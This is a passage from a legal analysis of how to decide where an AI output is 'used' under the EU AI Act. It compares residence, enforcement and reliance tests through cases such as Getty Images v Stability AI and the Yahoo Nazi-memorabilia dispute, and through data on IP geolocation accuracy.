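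The case was about which court could hear a claim, not which country's law applied, but it exposes a weakness in a test based on reliance alone. Suppose an investor in Utrecht read BP's press release at home, believed it, and bought shares online from there. Under section 148, both receipt and reliance took place in Utrecht. Yet on the CJEU's reasoning, BP could not foresee being sued in the Netherlands, even though it knew that people all over the world would read its announcements.

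The CJEU required BP to be able to foresee legal responsibility in a particular country. The European Commission's guidelines on deepfakes set a much looser standard, under which it is enough to foresee an audience. A company in Lagos that published AI-generated credit ratings of European businesses on a free website could expect EU readers, but it could fairly argue that it could not expect to be sued in each of their countries. Sending a rating directly to a bank in Paris would meet both standards.

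### The elements of a reliance test

These cases suggest three elements for deciding that someone used an AI output in a country:

1. **A recipient.** A person or organisation receives the output.
2. **An act.** The recipient does something because of it.
3. **A place.** The recipient does that thing in the country.

The first element comes from *Menashe* and section 148, and the other two come mainly from section 148. A possible limit, from *VEB*, is that the provider must have been able to foresee the place.

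In the original loan example, the bank receives the score in Paris and turns the woman down there because of it. The bank therefore uses the output in France, and the company in Lagos knows this. The place of use would still be France if the bank's files arrived at a data centre in Dublin, because storing a score is not acting on it. It would also still be France if the woman moved to Montréal. If a credit committee in London made the whole decision, the place of use would be London.

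The second element is harder to prove. A loan officer may have decided to refuse the woman because she had just lost her job, and only then looked at the score. Most refusals have several causes, and the file may not show which mattered. Colorado's material influence standard is easier to meet, because the score need not be the main reason for the refusal.

Sometimes the recipient responds by doing nothing. VEB's claim covered people who had kept their BP shares. In *FutureSelect Portfolio Management, Inc. v. Tremont Group Holdings, Inc* (2013), decided by the Washington Court of Appeals, an investment manager near Seattle said it had both made and kept investments because of assurances from Tremont, a New York firm. FutureSelect lost about $195 million when Bernard Madoff's fraud collapsed. A decision not to sell leaves no order or payment that a court could locate. Likewise, a bank could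 use AI scores to choose whom to invite to apply for a loan, and a woman with a low score would hear nothing. The best available place of use is probably the office where the bank drew up the list.

### A committee on a video call

Suppose the Paris bank's credit committee has two members in Paris, two in London and one in New York. They look at the score on a video call and vote to refuse the loan. Counting members produces a tie between France and the UK. Using the chair's location gives an answer, but that answer could change if the chair travels.

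It would be more sensible to place the decision at the office that carries it out and would have made the loan. This fits *NTP*'s emphasis on where someone obtains the benefit of a system, and a regulator could check the location from the bank's accounts. The drawback is that a bank can choose which of its offices makes a loan, much as parties to a trade can choose where it becomes binding.

A similar rule would help when people travel. A loan officer from Paris might read the score on her phone at Geneva airport and tap "decline". If only her physical location counts, she has used the score in Switzerland. Treating her as acting at the office where she normally works avoids that result. The British digital services tax likewise counts users where they normally are.

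### Reading in one country and acting in another

Tremont gave its assurances to FutureSelect's principal at meetings near Seattle and in New York, by phone and by letter. In its own *FutureSelect* ruling, the Washington Supreme Court held that FutureSelect might be able to show that it had received the statements and relied on them in Washington. The court did not decide which contacts mattered most, because the parties had not yet developed the evidence.

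The use of an AI output can be split between countries in the same way. An analyst in Paris might read the score and recommend a refusal to colleagues in London, who turn the woman down. Counting reading alone as use could make the AI Act apply whenever an employee opened a dashboard in the EU. But if only the final decision counted, the bank could avoid the Act by moving that decision to London and leaving all the other work in Paris.

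A better solution is to count every act someone takes because of the output. The analyst's recommendation is such an act, so the bank uses the score in both Paris and London. This approach can subject one score to the laws of two countries. It still fits the wording of point (c), which requires use in the EU but not only there.

### Software that acts on the output

Often nobody reads the score. The bank's software might compare it with a cutoff of 600 and email a refusal within a second. Misstatement law fits this case awkwardly, because a person who relies on a statement normally believes it, and software has no beliefs.

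The patent cases are more useful. The BlackBerry Relay forwarded emails automatically, and the court still treated the customers as the system's users. By analogy, the bank relies on the score through the rule it has set. It acts in Paris, where its staff chose the cutoff and where it makes the loans, even if the software runs in Singapore.

The analogy is weaker if the bank delegates more. Suppose the bank tells the Lagos company only to keep defaults below 3%, and the company's system chooses the cutoff, scores each applicant and sends the refusals itself. The bank never receives a score for the woman in Lyon. Only she receives anything, and she cannot act on the refusal she gets. *RIM v Motorola* would support placing the whole operation in Lagos. *Illumina* would support Paris, because in substance the system is making the bank's lending decisions. Paris is the better answer for a law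 that aims to prevent circumvention, because otherwise the Lagos company could escape point (c) by taking over more of the decision.

Software makes causation easier to test. Suppose an insurer in Milan feeds the Lagos score into a pricing model with 200 other inputs. An auditor can run the model again without the score and see whether the premium changes, which isn't possible with a loan officer who has already seen the score. The auditor still has to choose what to put in the score's place, and using an average score may produce a different result from leaving the field blank.

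## Getty Images v Stability AI: proving where an output was generated

In January 2023 Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued Stability AI in the English High Court over the image generator Stable Diffusion. The model was trained partly on pictures with Getty's watermark, and it sometimes put a similar mark on the images it generated. Getty said this infringed its UK trade marks. To succeed, it had to prove that people in the UK had generated such images. The court's judgment, *Getty Images v Stability AI* (2025), spends about 35 pages on whether Getty had proved this.

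Stability's web service, DreamStudio, ran on computers outside the UK, but the two sides argued only about whether any user in the UK had ever received a watermarked image.

### One image for each version

Both sides agreed that Getty had to show, for each version of the model, that more likely than not at least one output in the UK had carried a Getty watermark and at least one had carried the watermark of Getty's iStock brand. Each version needed separate proof because Stability had trained the versions on different selections of pictures and filtered them differently. Stability did not argue that a handful of images would be too trivial to matter (a "de minimis" defence), so a single image was enough.

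Getty had a file of watermarked images from real users, but accepted that nothing showed any of them came from the UK. It argued that the model works the same way everywhere, so an image made by an English speaker abroad was good evidence of what British users would get. The judge, Joanna Smith, agreed, because Stability had given her no reason to think that users in the UK differed from users elsewhere.

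Getty's side had also run experiments, and one of its witnesses had produced watermarked images in the UK. The judge gave this evidence weight only where the prompts resembled what ordinary users type. Many of the prompts were captions from Getty's website, either copied or reworded by ChatGPT. Stability answered with 10,000 prompts from real users of the later versions. Only one shared five or more words with a Getty caption: "a flower in the middle of the desert", which anybody might write. The judge therefore rejected the caption prompts, but she accepted prompts containing "vector art" or "news photo" because there was evidence that real people used those phrases.

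| Version | Getty watermark in the UK | iStock watermark in the UK | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2, 1.3 and 1.4 | Proved | Proved | User reports, "news photo" and "vector art" prompts, and Stability's concession that watermarks were "non-trivial" worldwide |
| 2.0 and 2.1 | Proved | Not proved | Images that users of 2.1 had posted, "news photo" prompts, and an email from DreamStudio's staff |
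| XL and 1.6 | Not proved | Not proved | Four images from Getty's own tests, all using captions or similar prompts |

The finding against Stability on the earliest versions covers only images that people made through its own online services. A university research group in Munich had published the downloadable copies, and the judge held that Stability was not responsible for them.

### The versions on which Getty failed

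In its main experiments, Getty tried 2,600 times to get a watermark out of XL and 1.6, and failed every time. Internal messages showed Stability's staff removing watermarked pictures from the training data before they released XL. The judge also found it striking that nobody on Reddit had complained about these versions, although users had complained about the earlier ones. Getty replied that people throw away a spoiled image. The judge accepted that they probably do, but said Getty still had to prove that such an image had existed.

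Better evidence was available, since Stability held more than 243 million images that DreamStudio users had generated. Its lawyers said transferring them would take 472 hours and storing them would be "incredibly expensive", and Getty's lawyers dropped the request. The judge had little sympathy for Getty, which could at least have examined a sample. Despite the concern about cost, each side had spent over £7 million by December 2025, according to Hersey (2025) in *Getty granted appeal bid in UK AI images dispute but costs mount*.

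Stability's own tests were too small to rule out watermarks. The company ran 1,000 real prompts through four versions, making 4,000 requests to each, and no watermarks appeared. But one of the four was version 1.4, which Stability accepted did produce them. If one image in 10,000 carried a watermark, a test of 4,000 images would have about a two-in-three chance of finding none. At that rate, a million images made in the UK would include about 100 with watermarks.

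The judge gave these tests very little weight, but she inferred from the other evidence that Stability's filters had stopped watermarks from appearing in ordinary use of XL and 1.6. That inference is less secure than her finding that Getty had not proved its case. Experts for both sides agreed that no filter removes every watermarked picture, and with so many images generated, even a very low rate of watermarks would be enough to produce a watermarked output.

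### A narrow finding, and no appeal on it

The judge called her findings of infringement "historic and extremely limited in scope". They rested on a few example images. One, which showed a Japanese temple garden, came from a user whose location nobody had established. She could not tell how many similar images people in the UK had generated, "or even on what scale".

Stability asked for permission to appeal, arguing that the evidence could not support the judge's conclusions about UK activity. The judge refused on 16 December 2025, in the High Court's *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025), because she saw no prospect of another court overturning those conclusions. Getty did get permission for its own appeal, but Popple and Acton (2026) explain that it concerns copyright, and whether the model itself is an "infringing copy". Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address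 all UK AI copyright questions* also describes it as a copyright appeal. The appeal should not affect the findings about UK users.

### What a provider can know about a user's location

Stability's lawyers told the court that UK users made only a fraction of the images on its services, but nobody had evidence of the fraction's size. DreamStudio's users had to open an account with a working email address, and at least some paid for credits. A provider that holds account and payment details can draw on several records to help show where its users were.

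| Record | What it shows | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| Account address | Where the customer claimed to live | A false or outdated entry, or a sign-up that asks only for an email address |
| Payment card | The country of the bank that issued it | People who move and keep their bank, company cards, some prepaid cards |
| IP address | Roughly where the connection joins the public internet | Virtual private networks (VPNs), company networks, addresses that many people share |
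| Device settings | The chosen language and time zone, and a satellite position if the user allows it | Settings that the user changes or never updates, refused permission |
| Request logs | Which account and IP address asked for each output, and when | Deletion, and every error in the records above |

Only the logs relate to a particular output. An account address may show that a customer lives in Leeds, but not that she was there when she made a particular image. An address is enough for tax authorities, who usually need to know where a customer normally is, but Getty's claim depended on what had happened in the UK.

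Resellers cause a different problem. Stability's developer platform let other companies build its models into their own products. When a customer of one of these companies asks for an image, the request may reach Stability from the company's server, under the company's account. The company may know where the customer is, but Stability won't unless the company tells it. In the loan example, the Lagos company's logs would likewise show only the bank in Paris.

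When people run a model on their own machines, the provider receives no log. Users could download most versions of Stable Diffusion and generate images offline. An article in evidence estimated that people had made 12.59 billion images with Stable Diffusion and models based on it, and that Stability's own channels accounted for 690 million. If those figures are right, Stability would have had no direct record of about 94% of the images.

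### The Yahoo panel of 2000

A French court faced this problem in 2000. Two French groups, the anti-racism league LICRA and a union of Jewish students, sued Yahoo because people in France could view Nazi memorabilia on its American auction site. On 22 May the judge, Jean-Jacques Gomez, ordered the company to make access from France impossible. Yahoo said no technology could do that, so in August he appointed a panel to check whether that was true. Antiques Trade Gazette's *It is possible to censor the web* names the panel's members as François Wallon of France, Ben Laurie of Britain and the American internet pioneer Vinton Cerf.

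The County Court of Paris' *Interim Court Order* (2000) sets out the panel's figures. The French association of internet providers said that 20.57% of its members' connections used addresses that could not be identified as French, which left about 79%. A survey had found that 87% of people who went online at home used one of those members. The panel put the share of French users whom Yahoo could identify at 70%, and multiplying the two figures gives almost exactly that:

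*0.79 × 0.87 ≈ 0.69*

This calculation treats every customer of a non-member as unidentifiable, so its result is probably too low. It also relies on a survey of home users, although company networks were one of the main difficulties because their users could appear to be wherever the network joined the internet. Customers of AOL, then a large internet provider, appeared to be in Virginia. Other people used "anonymizer" sites to hide their addresses.

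For visitors with ambiguous addresses, the panel considered a sworn declaration of nationality. A small file on the visitor's computer would save them from having to make it again. According to Religion News Service (2000), the experts expected screening that included questions about nationality and residence to be 90% effective. If addresses alone caught 70%, the other measures had to catch two-thirds of the remaining 30% to reach that figure, and the questions relied on people telling the truth even when it meant being refused something they wanted. Nationality was also an odd way to identify people in France, since a German living in Paris could truthfully deny being French.

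The judge confirmed his order on 20 November and rejected Yahoo's objection to his jurisdiction. He noted that the company already showed advertisements in French to people who visited the auction site from France. An AI provider that sets prices or chooses advertisements by country would also struggle to claim that it cannot tell where its users are.

He also accepted a filter that everyone knew would miss some people. That is reasonable for a duty to block access, because a filter that stops 90% of visitors achieves most of the law's purpose. Such a filter is much less useful to a company whose legal position changes as soon as one person gets through.

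### How accurate IP geolocation is now

Companies estimate a user's country by looking up the IP address in a commercial database. *Lost in the Prefix* (Nabi, Bliton and colleagues, 2026) tested four of these databases in early 2026 against 37,302 observations from 175 countries. Some came from RIPE Atlas, a network of small measuring devices whose operators report each device's location. The rest came from internet speed tests at schools with known coordinates, which added many more mobile connections and poorer countries.

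Each database gave the wrong country in fewer than 1% of observations, but locations within countries were much less accurate. The median error was 3 to 16 km for fixed connections and 179 to 207 km for mobile ones. Mobile errors were larger because a database gives one location to a whole block of addresses, which a mobile operator may spread across a wide region. An error of 200 km seldom changes which country's law applies to someone in the middle of Brazil, but it can place someone in Strasbourg on the German side of the border.

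The wrong-country errors were also clustered. Two of the databases each wrongly located 167 Fijian satellite connections in the United States, which made up more than two-fifths of each database's wrong-country errors. A database's overall error rate is therefore a poor estimate of its error rate for a particular country or type of connection.

Nabi and colleagues also removed addresses that appeared at more than one place, since these were likely to belong to VPNs or shared systems. This made sense for testing the databases, but it excluded many of the cases that troubled the Yahoo panel. The panel was estimating how many of all French users Yahoo could recognise, while the newer test covers mostly stable connections whose users were not hiding their location, so the two figures do not show that identification has improved from 70% to 99% since 2000.

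Geolocation is far less accurate for addresses that already look suspicious. *Leveraging Traceroute Inconsistencies to Improve IP Geolocation* (2025) used the travel time of signals to correct doubtful locations, and about 30% of the corrected addresses were in a different country from the one listed in the databases. That figure applies only to suspicious addresses, but a regulator investigating one disputed output may well be dealing with such an address.

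Even a tiny error rate can make a provider appear to have users in a country where it has none. Suppose a provider has a million customers, none of them in Luxembourg, and its location database wrongly places one in 10,000 of them there. Its logs will show 100 customers in Luxembourg. That error would barely affect a tax that divides revenue between countries, but under a rule that a single use can trigger, any one of those 100 records would appear to prove that the rule applies.

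### One use among 10,000 copies

Suppose a company distributes 10,000 copies of an AI system, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance that someone will use it in France. The chance that a particular copy is not used there is 0.9999. If the copies are independent of one another, the chance that none of them is used there is 0.9999 multiplied by itself 10,000 times, or about 37%. The chance of at least one French use is therefore about 63%. In general, for *n* copies that each have a chance *p*:

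*chance of at least one use = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*

| Copies | Expected uses in France | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 30,000 | 3 | 95% |
| 100,000 | 10 | 99.995% |

At about 6,930 copies, a French use becomes more likely than not. That is the standard of proof in an English civil case, so a claimant might in theory win without identifying a single French user. *Getty* suggests that a court would not accept the formula without a defensible value for *p*. The judge reasoned from large numbers for the early versions, where the small UK share was "still likely to be a very considerable number of images", but declined to do so for the later ones, where nobody could say how often watermarks appeared.

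It also assumes the copies are independent, which is often wrong. If all 10,000 copies go to one distributor, either all of them will reach France or none will, depending on whether the distributor enters the French market. The expected number of uses is still one, but the chance of any use could be as low as 1 in 10,000. A provider can learn more about its exposure by asking a few large customers where they operate than by counting copies.

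Under a single-use rule, a large provider that takes precautions can face the same risk as a careless one a hundredth of its size. A company with a million copies would expect 100 French uses. If it blocks 99% of them, it still expects one, and the chance of at least one is back to 63%.

Point (c) of the EU's AI Act sets no minimum number of uses, so on a literal reading one use may be enough. Requiring the provider to foresee the use narrows this only if the provider must foresee use by a particular customer or through a particular channel. A company that has distributed a million copies can foresee that somebody will use one in France without knowing who. If that general knowledge counts, the requirement excludes hardly any popular products.

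A single-use rule is also much harsher for duties about how a provider designs and tests its system than for a duty to label a deepfake. The labelling duty can be limited to the one video that reached France. Design and testing duties can't be limited in this way, because the provider has to perform them before it knows where any output will go.

A legislature could instead require a minimum number of uses, say 100 a year. A company that expects one French use would then almost never be covered, and one that expects 200 almost always would be, so coverage would depend on scale rather than luck. But a minimum is harder to prove. Getty could establish that at least one person in the UK had received a watermarked image, but it would have lost on the same evidence if the rule had required 100. The legislature would probably have to require providers to keep counts, as France does for its digital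 services tax, and even then nobody could count the outputs of models that people run on their own machines.

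## Residence, enforcement and reliance compared on the same facts

The residence, enforcement and reliance tests give the same answer when the provider, the business that uses an output and the affected person are all in one country. They can differ when one of these parties is in a different country. The six situations below all cross borders, and each raises the question of whether the output counts as used in the EU.

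Five of the cases appeared earlier and are slightly changed here. The man in the police face search lives in Lyon instead of Leeds, so that EU law may apply. The deepfake is a Brazilian advertiser's video on the open web. It shows an actress who lives in Paris, and a viewer in Lisbon buys the advertised product because of it.

The sixth involves AI agents, systems that carry out a task in several steps without a person directing each step. A furniture retailer in Milan uses an agent to choose suppliers. The agent queries another agent, run by a company in Singapore, for a rating of a self-employed carpenter in Tunis. The rating is low, so the retailer's agent cancels an order, and nobody at either company reads the rating.

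We assume none of the businesses that produced these outputs has an office or assets in the EU. The result of the enforcement test then depends on whom the law holds responsible, so the test needs two columns. One covers only the business that produced the output, and the other also covers any business that acted on it.

| Situation | Residence | Enforcement: producer only | Enforcement: producer or business user | Reliance |
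|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lagos company scores a woman in Lyon for a Paris bank | Yes | No | Yes, the bank | Yes, Paris |
| Swiss employer ranks an applicant from Milan for a Swiss job | Yes | No | No | No, Switzerland |
| UK designer's logo, which a Moroccan client takes to France | No affected person | No | Yes, the client's French office | Yes, France |
| American company finds a man in Lyon for police in Panama | Yes | No | No | No, Panama |
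| Brazilian deepfake of an actress in Paris | Yes | No | No | Yes, Lisbon |
| Singapore agent rates a Tunisian carpenter for a Milan retailer's agent | No, Tunis | No | Yes, the retailer | Yes, Milan |

All three tests agree only about the credit score, and only under the broader version of the enforcement test. Reliance and broad enforcement agree in five of the six situations, because a business that acts on an output usually has an office where it acts. Residence and reliance agree in only two, the credit score and the deepfake. The six situations are awkward cases, so these counts are no guide to how often the tests would agree in everyday business.

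Only the residence test applies EU law when someone outside the EU judges a person inside it, as happened to the applicant in Milan and the man in Lyon. The same test leaves out the carpenter, who lives outside the EU and was judged by a business inside it.

### Four practical questions

A test also has to work for the companies that must comply with it and the authorities that must apply it.

| Question | Residence | Enforcement | Reliance |
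|---|---|---|---|
| Can the provider know the answer before releasing the output? | Often, if the output is about a named person whose address is on file | It knows where its own assets are, but not always its customers' | Yes for a known customer, but not after resale |
| Can an authority prove it afterwards? | Usually, from the affected person's own records | Yes, once it finds an office or assets | Only with the recipient's files, and with difficulty if the decision had several causes |
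| Can a party avoid the law by rearranging the chain? | Hardly | Easily, by keeping nothing in the country | Sometimes, by moving the decision |
| How many countries can claim at once? | One for each affected person, so many for a large group | Usually few | One or two for a private output, many for a public one |

The last question matters most for outputs about many people. If the Swiss employer ranks 300 applicants from 20 countries, a single ranking could be subject to all 20 countries' laws under a residence test, but is subject only to Switzerland's under a reliance test.

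In *AI and Private International Law*, Svantesson uses "hyper regulation" for situations in which overlapping laws become too complex for anyone to obey and the risk of enforcement is more than theoretical. The second condition matters because the laws of 20 countries burden the employer much less if 18 of those countries could never act against it.

The residence test is the hardest to avoid because companies can move their servers and staff but not the affected person. Yew and colleagues describe Google's attempt to escape an Illinois law on biometric data by arguing that its conduct took place in the cloud and on remote servers. The court refused to dismiss the case, emphasizing that Illinois residents had taken the photographs and uploaded them through an Illinois internet address.

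### Residence: protection without foresight

The woman in Lyon has no say in where her bank buys its scores or where its credit committee meets. Two companies can choose by contract which law governs many of their dealings with each other, but she is not a party to the contract. In *Against Cyberanarchy*, a well-known defence of states' power to regulate the internet, Goldsmith (1998) distinguishes default rules, which parties can change by agreement, from mandatory laws, which they cannot. One of the main purposes of mandatory laws is to protect third parties like her.

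European courts already give weight to a victim's home in some online cases. Treppoz (2026), in *Deepfakes and Private International Law*, explains that someone defamed by a newspaper can sue in each EU country where it circulates, but only for the harm done there. In *eDate* (2011), the CJEU let victims of online infringements of personality rights, such as control over one's image, sue for all the damage in the country where they have their "centre of interests", which is usually where they live. A court with jurisdiction over all the damage can also order the material removed worldwide.

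*eDate* gives only limited support to a residence test, because the case decides which court may hear a claim, not which country's law the court applies. Treppoz illustrates the difference with the influencer Khaby Lame, assuming that he lives in Italy and has only Senegalese nationality. An Italian court could hear his claim over a deepfake, but under Italy's rules it would apply Senegalese law to decide whether he had the right he claimed.

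The main objection to the residence test is that it can make a provider liable in countries it never thought about. In *Against "Against Cyberanarchy"*, a reply to Goldsmith, Post (2002) explains why this is worse online. Post imagines a map with a point of light for every event that affects Singapore. In 1450 nearly all the lights would have been in or around Singapore, and even in 1950 there would have been a bright cluster there. On a map of online events, the lights would be scattered all over the world. A rule based on local effects used to limit which countries could claim jurisdiction over an event, but Post argues that it no longer does.

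Goldsmith answered part of this by pointing out that overlapping claims were common long before the internet. The US Supreme Court, for example, applied American competition law to London reinsurers for conduct that was legal in England, because that conduct had substantial effects in the United States. Goldsmith thought states might come to accept a limit on such claims where the local effects were truly unforeseeable or uncontrollable. He wrote in 1998 that no country had yet held a content provider liable for unforeseen effects in an unknown place.

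Post replies that a rule can be reasonable for one transaction and unreasonable for millions. He gives the example of Netcom, an internet company whose system automatically copied Scientology texts that a critic posted to a discussion group. American copyright law did not require knowledge or intent for infringement, so Netcom seemed to have infringed. The judge held in 1995 that Netcom was not directly liable, because the reasoning that made it liable would also have applied to every other server that passed on the message.

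Post's argument is strong for the deepfake, which anyone can watch, but much weaker for the credit score. The Lagos company scores identified individuals, and it could refuse to score anyone whose country the bank has not supplied. The face search falls in between. The American company does not know where most people in its database live, but it chose to collect their pictures without finding out.

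*Technology and Internet Jurisdiction*, a 2005 essay, compares attempts to deny jurisdiction to the states where users and victims are with a denial-of-service attack, which floods a website with traffic until it stops working. It argues that such attempts would prevent states from protecting their citizens online. This is a good reason not to let technology defeat every claim based on residence, but it does not help a provider that had no way of knowing where the affected person was.

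The residence test also covers foreign decisions that have little to do with the EU, such as a Swiss employer's choice of staff for a Swiss office. Nothing in the test itself excludes such decisions, so the better response is to add a condition.

### Enforcement: realism and circularity

A law that nobody can enforce may do little for the people it is meant to protect. Goldsmith notes that the island of Tobago could pass a law claiming to bind the whole world, but the law's effective reach would depend on Tobago's power to enforce it. He lists three main ways in which a state can enforce its law against someone:

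- The person or their assets are in the state.
- A court elsewhere agrees to enforce the state's judgment.
- Another country extradites the person, which usually requires the conduct to be a crime in both countries.

*Enforcing Law Online* (Kerr, 2007) mentions the prospect that France would seize Yahoo's French assets as one of the pressures on the company in its dispute over Nazi memorabilia. Clearview has no comparable assets in Europe, and European regulators have struggled to collect the fines they imposed on it.

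Goldsmith accepts that a state may make rules about harmful local effects even when it cannot easily punish those who cause them, so he does not use enforcement to decide which laws apply. He argues that a company's exposure to many laws is less serious than it looks, because few of the countries concerned can act against it. Turning this observation into a test for where an output is used creates problems that his argument avoids.

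One problem with the enforcement test is that it is circular. A French regulator may seize a company's money only if French law already applies to the company, so the legal power to seize it can't be the reason the law applies. The test's reference to "those responsible" is circular too. In the credit score case, France can enforce if the bank counts as responsible for using the score, but deciding whether the bank is responsible already requires applying a law.

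Svantesson's idea of "market sovereignty" offers a way out of the first circle. In a post for Oxford University Press's blog, Svantesson calls locating an online action "a clumsy legal fiction" in many cases. Svantesson proposes instead that a state has jurisdiction over online conduct if it can effectively use "market destroying measures" on the market to which the conduct relates. Blocking a service or making app stores drop it could plausibly qualify. Whether a state can do these things is mostly a question of fact, and one can answer it before deciding whether the state's law applies.

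Market sovereignty also resolves much of the complaint that an enforcement test rewards companies for keeping no local assets. A chatbot company with paying customers in Italy can close its Milan office, but it can't keep those customers if Italy cuts off access and payments. This doesn't work for Clearview's searches for police in Panama. Clearview has no customers in France, so France has no market to destroy, even though the man affected is in Lyon.

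The objection that law would follow power is harder to answer. Losing the EU market would hurt almost any large provider, but many could easily do without a small country's market. If jurisdiction depended on this market pressure, people in small or poor countries would have the least protection from foreign AI systems. Svantesson recognises that his approach needs safeguards and wants a way to balance the interests involved, comparable to the doctrine of forum non conveniens, under which a court can decline a case that another court is better placed to hear.

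He has also proposed replacing territoriality with three requirements, which Ryngaert lists as a substantial connection, a legitimate interest and reasonableness. These would stop a powerful state from regulating conduct merely because it can, but they wouldn't give a weak state more power. They would also bring back the question that the enforcement test was supposed to replace, because a court would still have to decide what makes a connection substantial, and residence and reliance are obvious candidates.

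A country's ability to enforce its law against a provider can also change over time. Goldsmith points out that a theoretical liability can become real when a provider travels to the regulating country or moves assets there. If the Lagos company opened a Paris branch in 2028, anyone applying an enforcement test would have to decide whether its 2026 scores had become outputs used in France. Assessing enforceability as of the moment of release would give the company certainty, but would also let a company release its outputs first and open the branch later.

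States can enforce a law indirectly without making enforcement the test for whether it applies. Goldsmith describes how states regulate local users, internet providers, equipment and payment companies to control the effects of content from abroad. These rules only need to make the foreign activity costly enough to reduce it. In the credit score case, France can require the bank to buy only scores that meet EU standards, and the Lagos company must then meet those standards or lose the customer.

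### Reliance: decisions taken somewhere else

The reliance test fits the words "used in the Union" better than the other two tests do. An employer uses a ranking when choosing whom to interview, but an applicant who never sees the ranking does not use it. Okoro and Radeljić similarly write that an output that passes through human reviewers may still count as used where it "informs or supports a decision". They advise companies to record where they deliver outputs and which decisions those outputs influence. Such records would also help an authority prove reliance.

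A law that depends on where the employer or the police acted does not protect people judged by someone abroad, such as the applicant in Milan and the man in Lyon. This looks like a serious defect under Goldsmith's defence of internet regulation, which starts from the idea that a state has a legitimate interest in harm suffered on its territory.

The best reply relies on Treppoz's distinction between rules that other countries could copy and rules that only extend one country's reach. French copyright law, for example, applies to a satellite broadcast if the signal is sent up from France, and the same rule would apply German law to a signal sent up from Germany. Treppoz contrasts this with EU digital laws, which have more than one connecting factor and determine only when EU law applies. An Indian AI provider can therefore face contradictory orders from India, where it is established, and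 the EU, where it sells.

If every country used a reliance test and applied its own AI law to decisions taken on its territory, Swiss law would protect the applicant in Milan and EU law would protect the carpenter in Tunis. People judged from abroad would lose their own country's protection but gain that of the country where the decision was made. This would help the carpenter, because Italian authorities can inspect the retailer and Tunisian ones probably can't.

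The reply depends on the other country having a suitable law. It is fairly persuasive for Switzerland, which has its own employment and data protection law, but much less so for a police search in a country that does not restrict facial recognition. Svantesson counts such gaps, in which no country's law applies, among the main challenges of regulating online activity.

A business can also avoid jurisdiction by moving the final decision abroad. Counting recommendations as well as final decisions limits this, but the business can still move the whole process abroad.

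### Chains of AI agents

A long chain of agents complicates the reliance test more than the residence test. Suppose the Milan retailer's agent passes the carpenter's low rating to a shipping company's agent in Rotterdam, which cancels a container, and then to an insurer's agent in Zurich, which raises a premium. The reliance test now points to Italy, the Netherlands and Switzerland, while the residence test still points only to Tunisia.

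The company in Singapore might not know about any of this. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) reports that no technical legal infrastructure yet attributes responsibility for agents' conduct across organisations in real time. Identity checks do not fill this gap. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026), which designs an identity system for agents in China, compares using such an identity abroad to presenting a national identity card in place of a passport. Countries would have to recognise each other's agent identities or adopt a separate mechanism, and they have done neither.

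An agent might work out the applicable law for itself. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) suggests that AI systems could consult regularly updated databases of each country's rules. It lists several possible connecting factors, including where the system operates and where its servers, its developer or deployer, and affected persons are located. A database could give the Singapore agent the Italian rules only if the agent already knew that Italy was involved.

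The simplest solution is to require the requesting agent to declare the country where its operator will act on the answer. The retailer's agent would declare Italy, and the Singapore company could then apply EU rules or refuse the request. If the agent falsely declared Tunisia, the company would have a good argument that it could not have foreseen the use in the EU. The retailer would still be responsible for its agent, because it is a deployer established in the EU.

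### Combining the tests

Since each test fails in different situations, a legislature might combine them. Of the six cases in the first table, a law that required both residence and reliance in the EU would cover only the credit score and the deepfake. A law that required either would cover all six, including the harmless logo and the Swiss employer's choice of staff.

More selective combinations add a condition about the provider, or use different tests for different outputs.

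| Combined test | Situations that count as use in the EU | Situations it handles badly |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance, if foreseeable | Credit score, deepfake, sometimes the agents | Face search, deepfake, agents |
| Residence, if marketed there, with fallbacks | Credit score, probably the agents | Face search, deepfake |
| Bartylla's three steps | Credit score, deepfake, probably the agents, possibly the face search | Logo, deepfake |

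The first is close to the European Commission's approach in its 2026 transparency guidelines. It covers the credit score, which the Lagos company knowingly sends to Paris, and excludes the logo, so it removes most of the problem that Hickman and Harper raised.

The condition barely limits the law's reach over the deepfake, because the European Commission treats posting content on the open web as foreseeing its use in the EU. The Commission also does not ask whether a viewer acts on the content, so its approach is broader than a reliance test.

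Such a rule could easily cover something harmless, as in Svantesson's example of AI-generated sounds. A company outside Europe generates new sounds, and music software that includes them reaches users in the EU. Svantesson finds it odd that the AI Act might apply. A foreseeability condition would not exclude them if the company knew the software was on sale in Europe, although the sounds would probably trigger few duties.

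What counts as foreseeable also changes over time. Goldsmith expected courts to demand more of online publishers as it became cheaper to control where information went. A provider that could reasonably plead ignorance in 1998 might not be able to today, if a location check costs it almost nothing. That is fair to affected persons, but the same conduct can become subject to the law within a few years.

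This combination fails completely in the face search case. Police in Panama act on the result there, so it doesn't matter that the American company could foresee finding people who live in France.

An existing EU rule combines residence with a condition about the market. Poesen, in *Jigsaw Pieces Falling into Place*, explains how Article 5 of the Rome II Regulation chooses the law for claims about defective products. A court works through three possibilities in order:

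1. the country where the injured person habitually lives
2. the country where someone acquired the product
3. the country where the damage occurred

Each country qualifies only if the product was on the market there. If the company could not reasonably foresee that, the law of its home country applies instead. An exception also covers cases that are clearly much more closely connected with another country.

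If a legislature adapted this rule to AI outputs, the credit score would count as used in France, where the woman lives and the Lagos company sells its scores. The rule would not cover the Swiss employer, because it does not market rankings in Italy. For the carpenter, a court would first consider Tunisia, the only country a plain residence test would consider. Because the Singapore company does not sell ratings there, the court would then consider Italy, where the retailer acquired the rating, and apply Italian law if the company sells there.

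The rule does not help the man in Lyon, because Clearview does not sell its searches in France. How it applies to the deepfake is uncertain. Poesen thinks a product can be on the market in a country without being advertised there, as long as someone has released it into the stream of commerce in that country. A free video that anyone can open fits that description only loosely.

The fallback to the company's home law would also be less useful in an AI statute than in a lawsuit. A court in Milan can apply Singapore law to a claim for damages, but a regulator there generally enforces only its own country's rules, so it would have to drop the case.

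The remaining approach uses different tests for different outputs, as Bartylla does with his three steps (physical effect, existing EU law, affected person). Of the three combinations in the table, only this one might protect the man in Lyon, and only if EU courts read the GDPR as the British tribunal did in Clearview's case. The logo fits none of the steps, and the deepfake fits only the third, which is the broadest.

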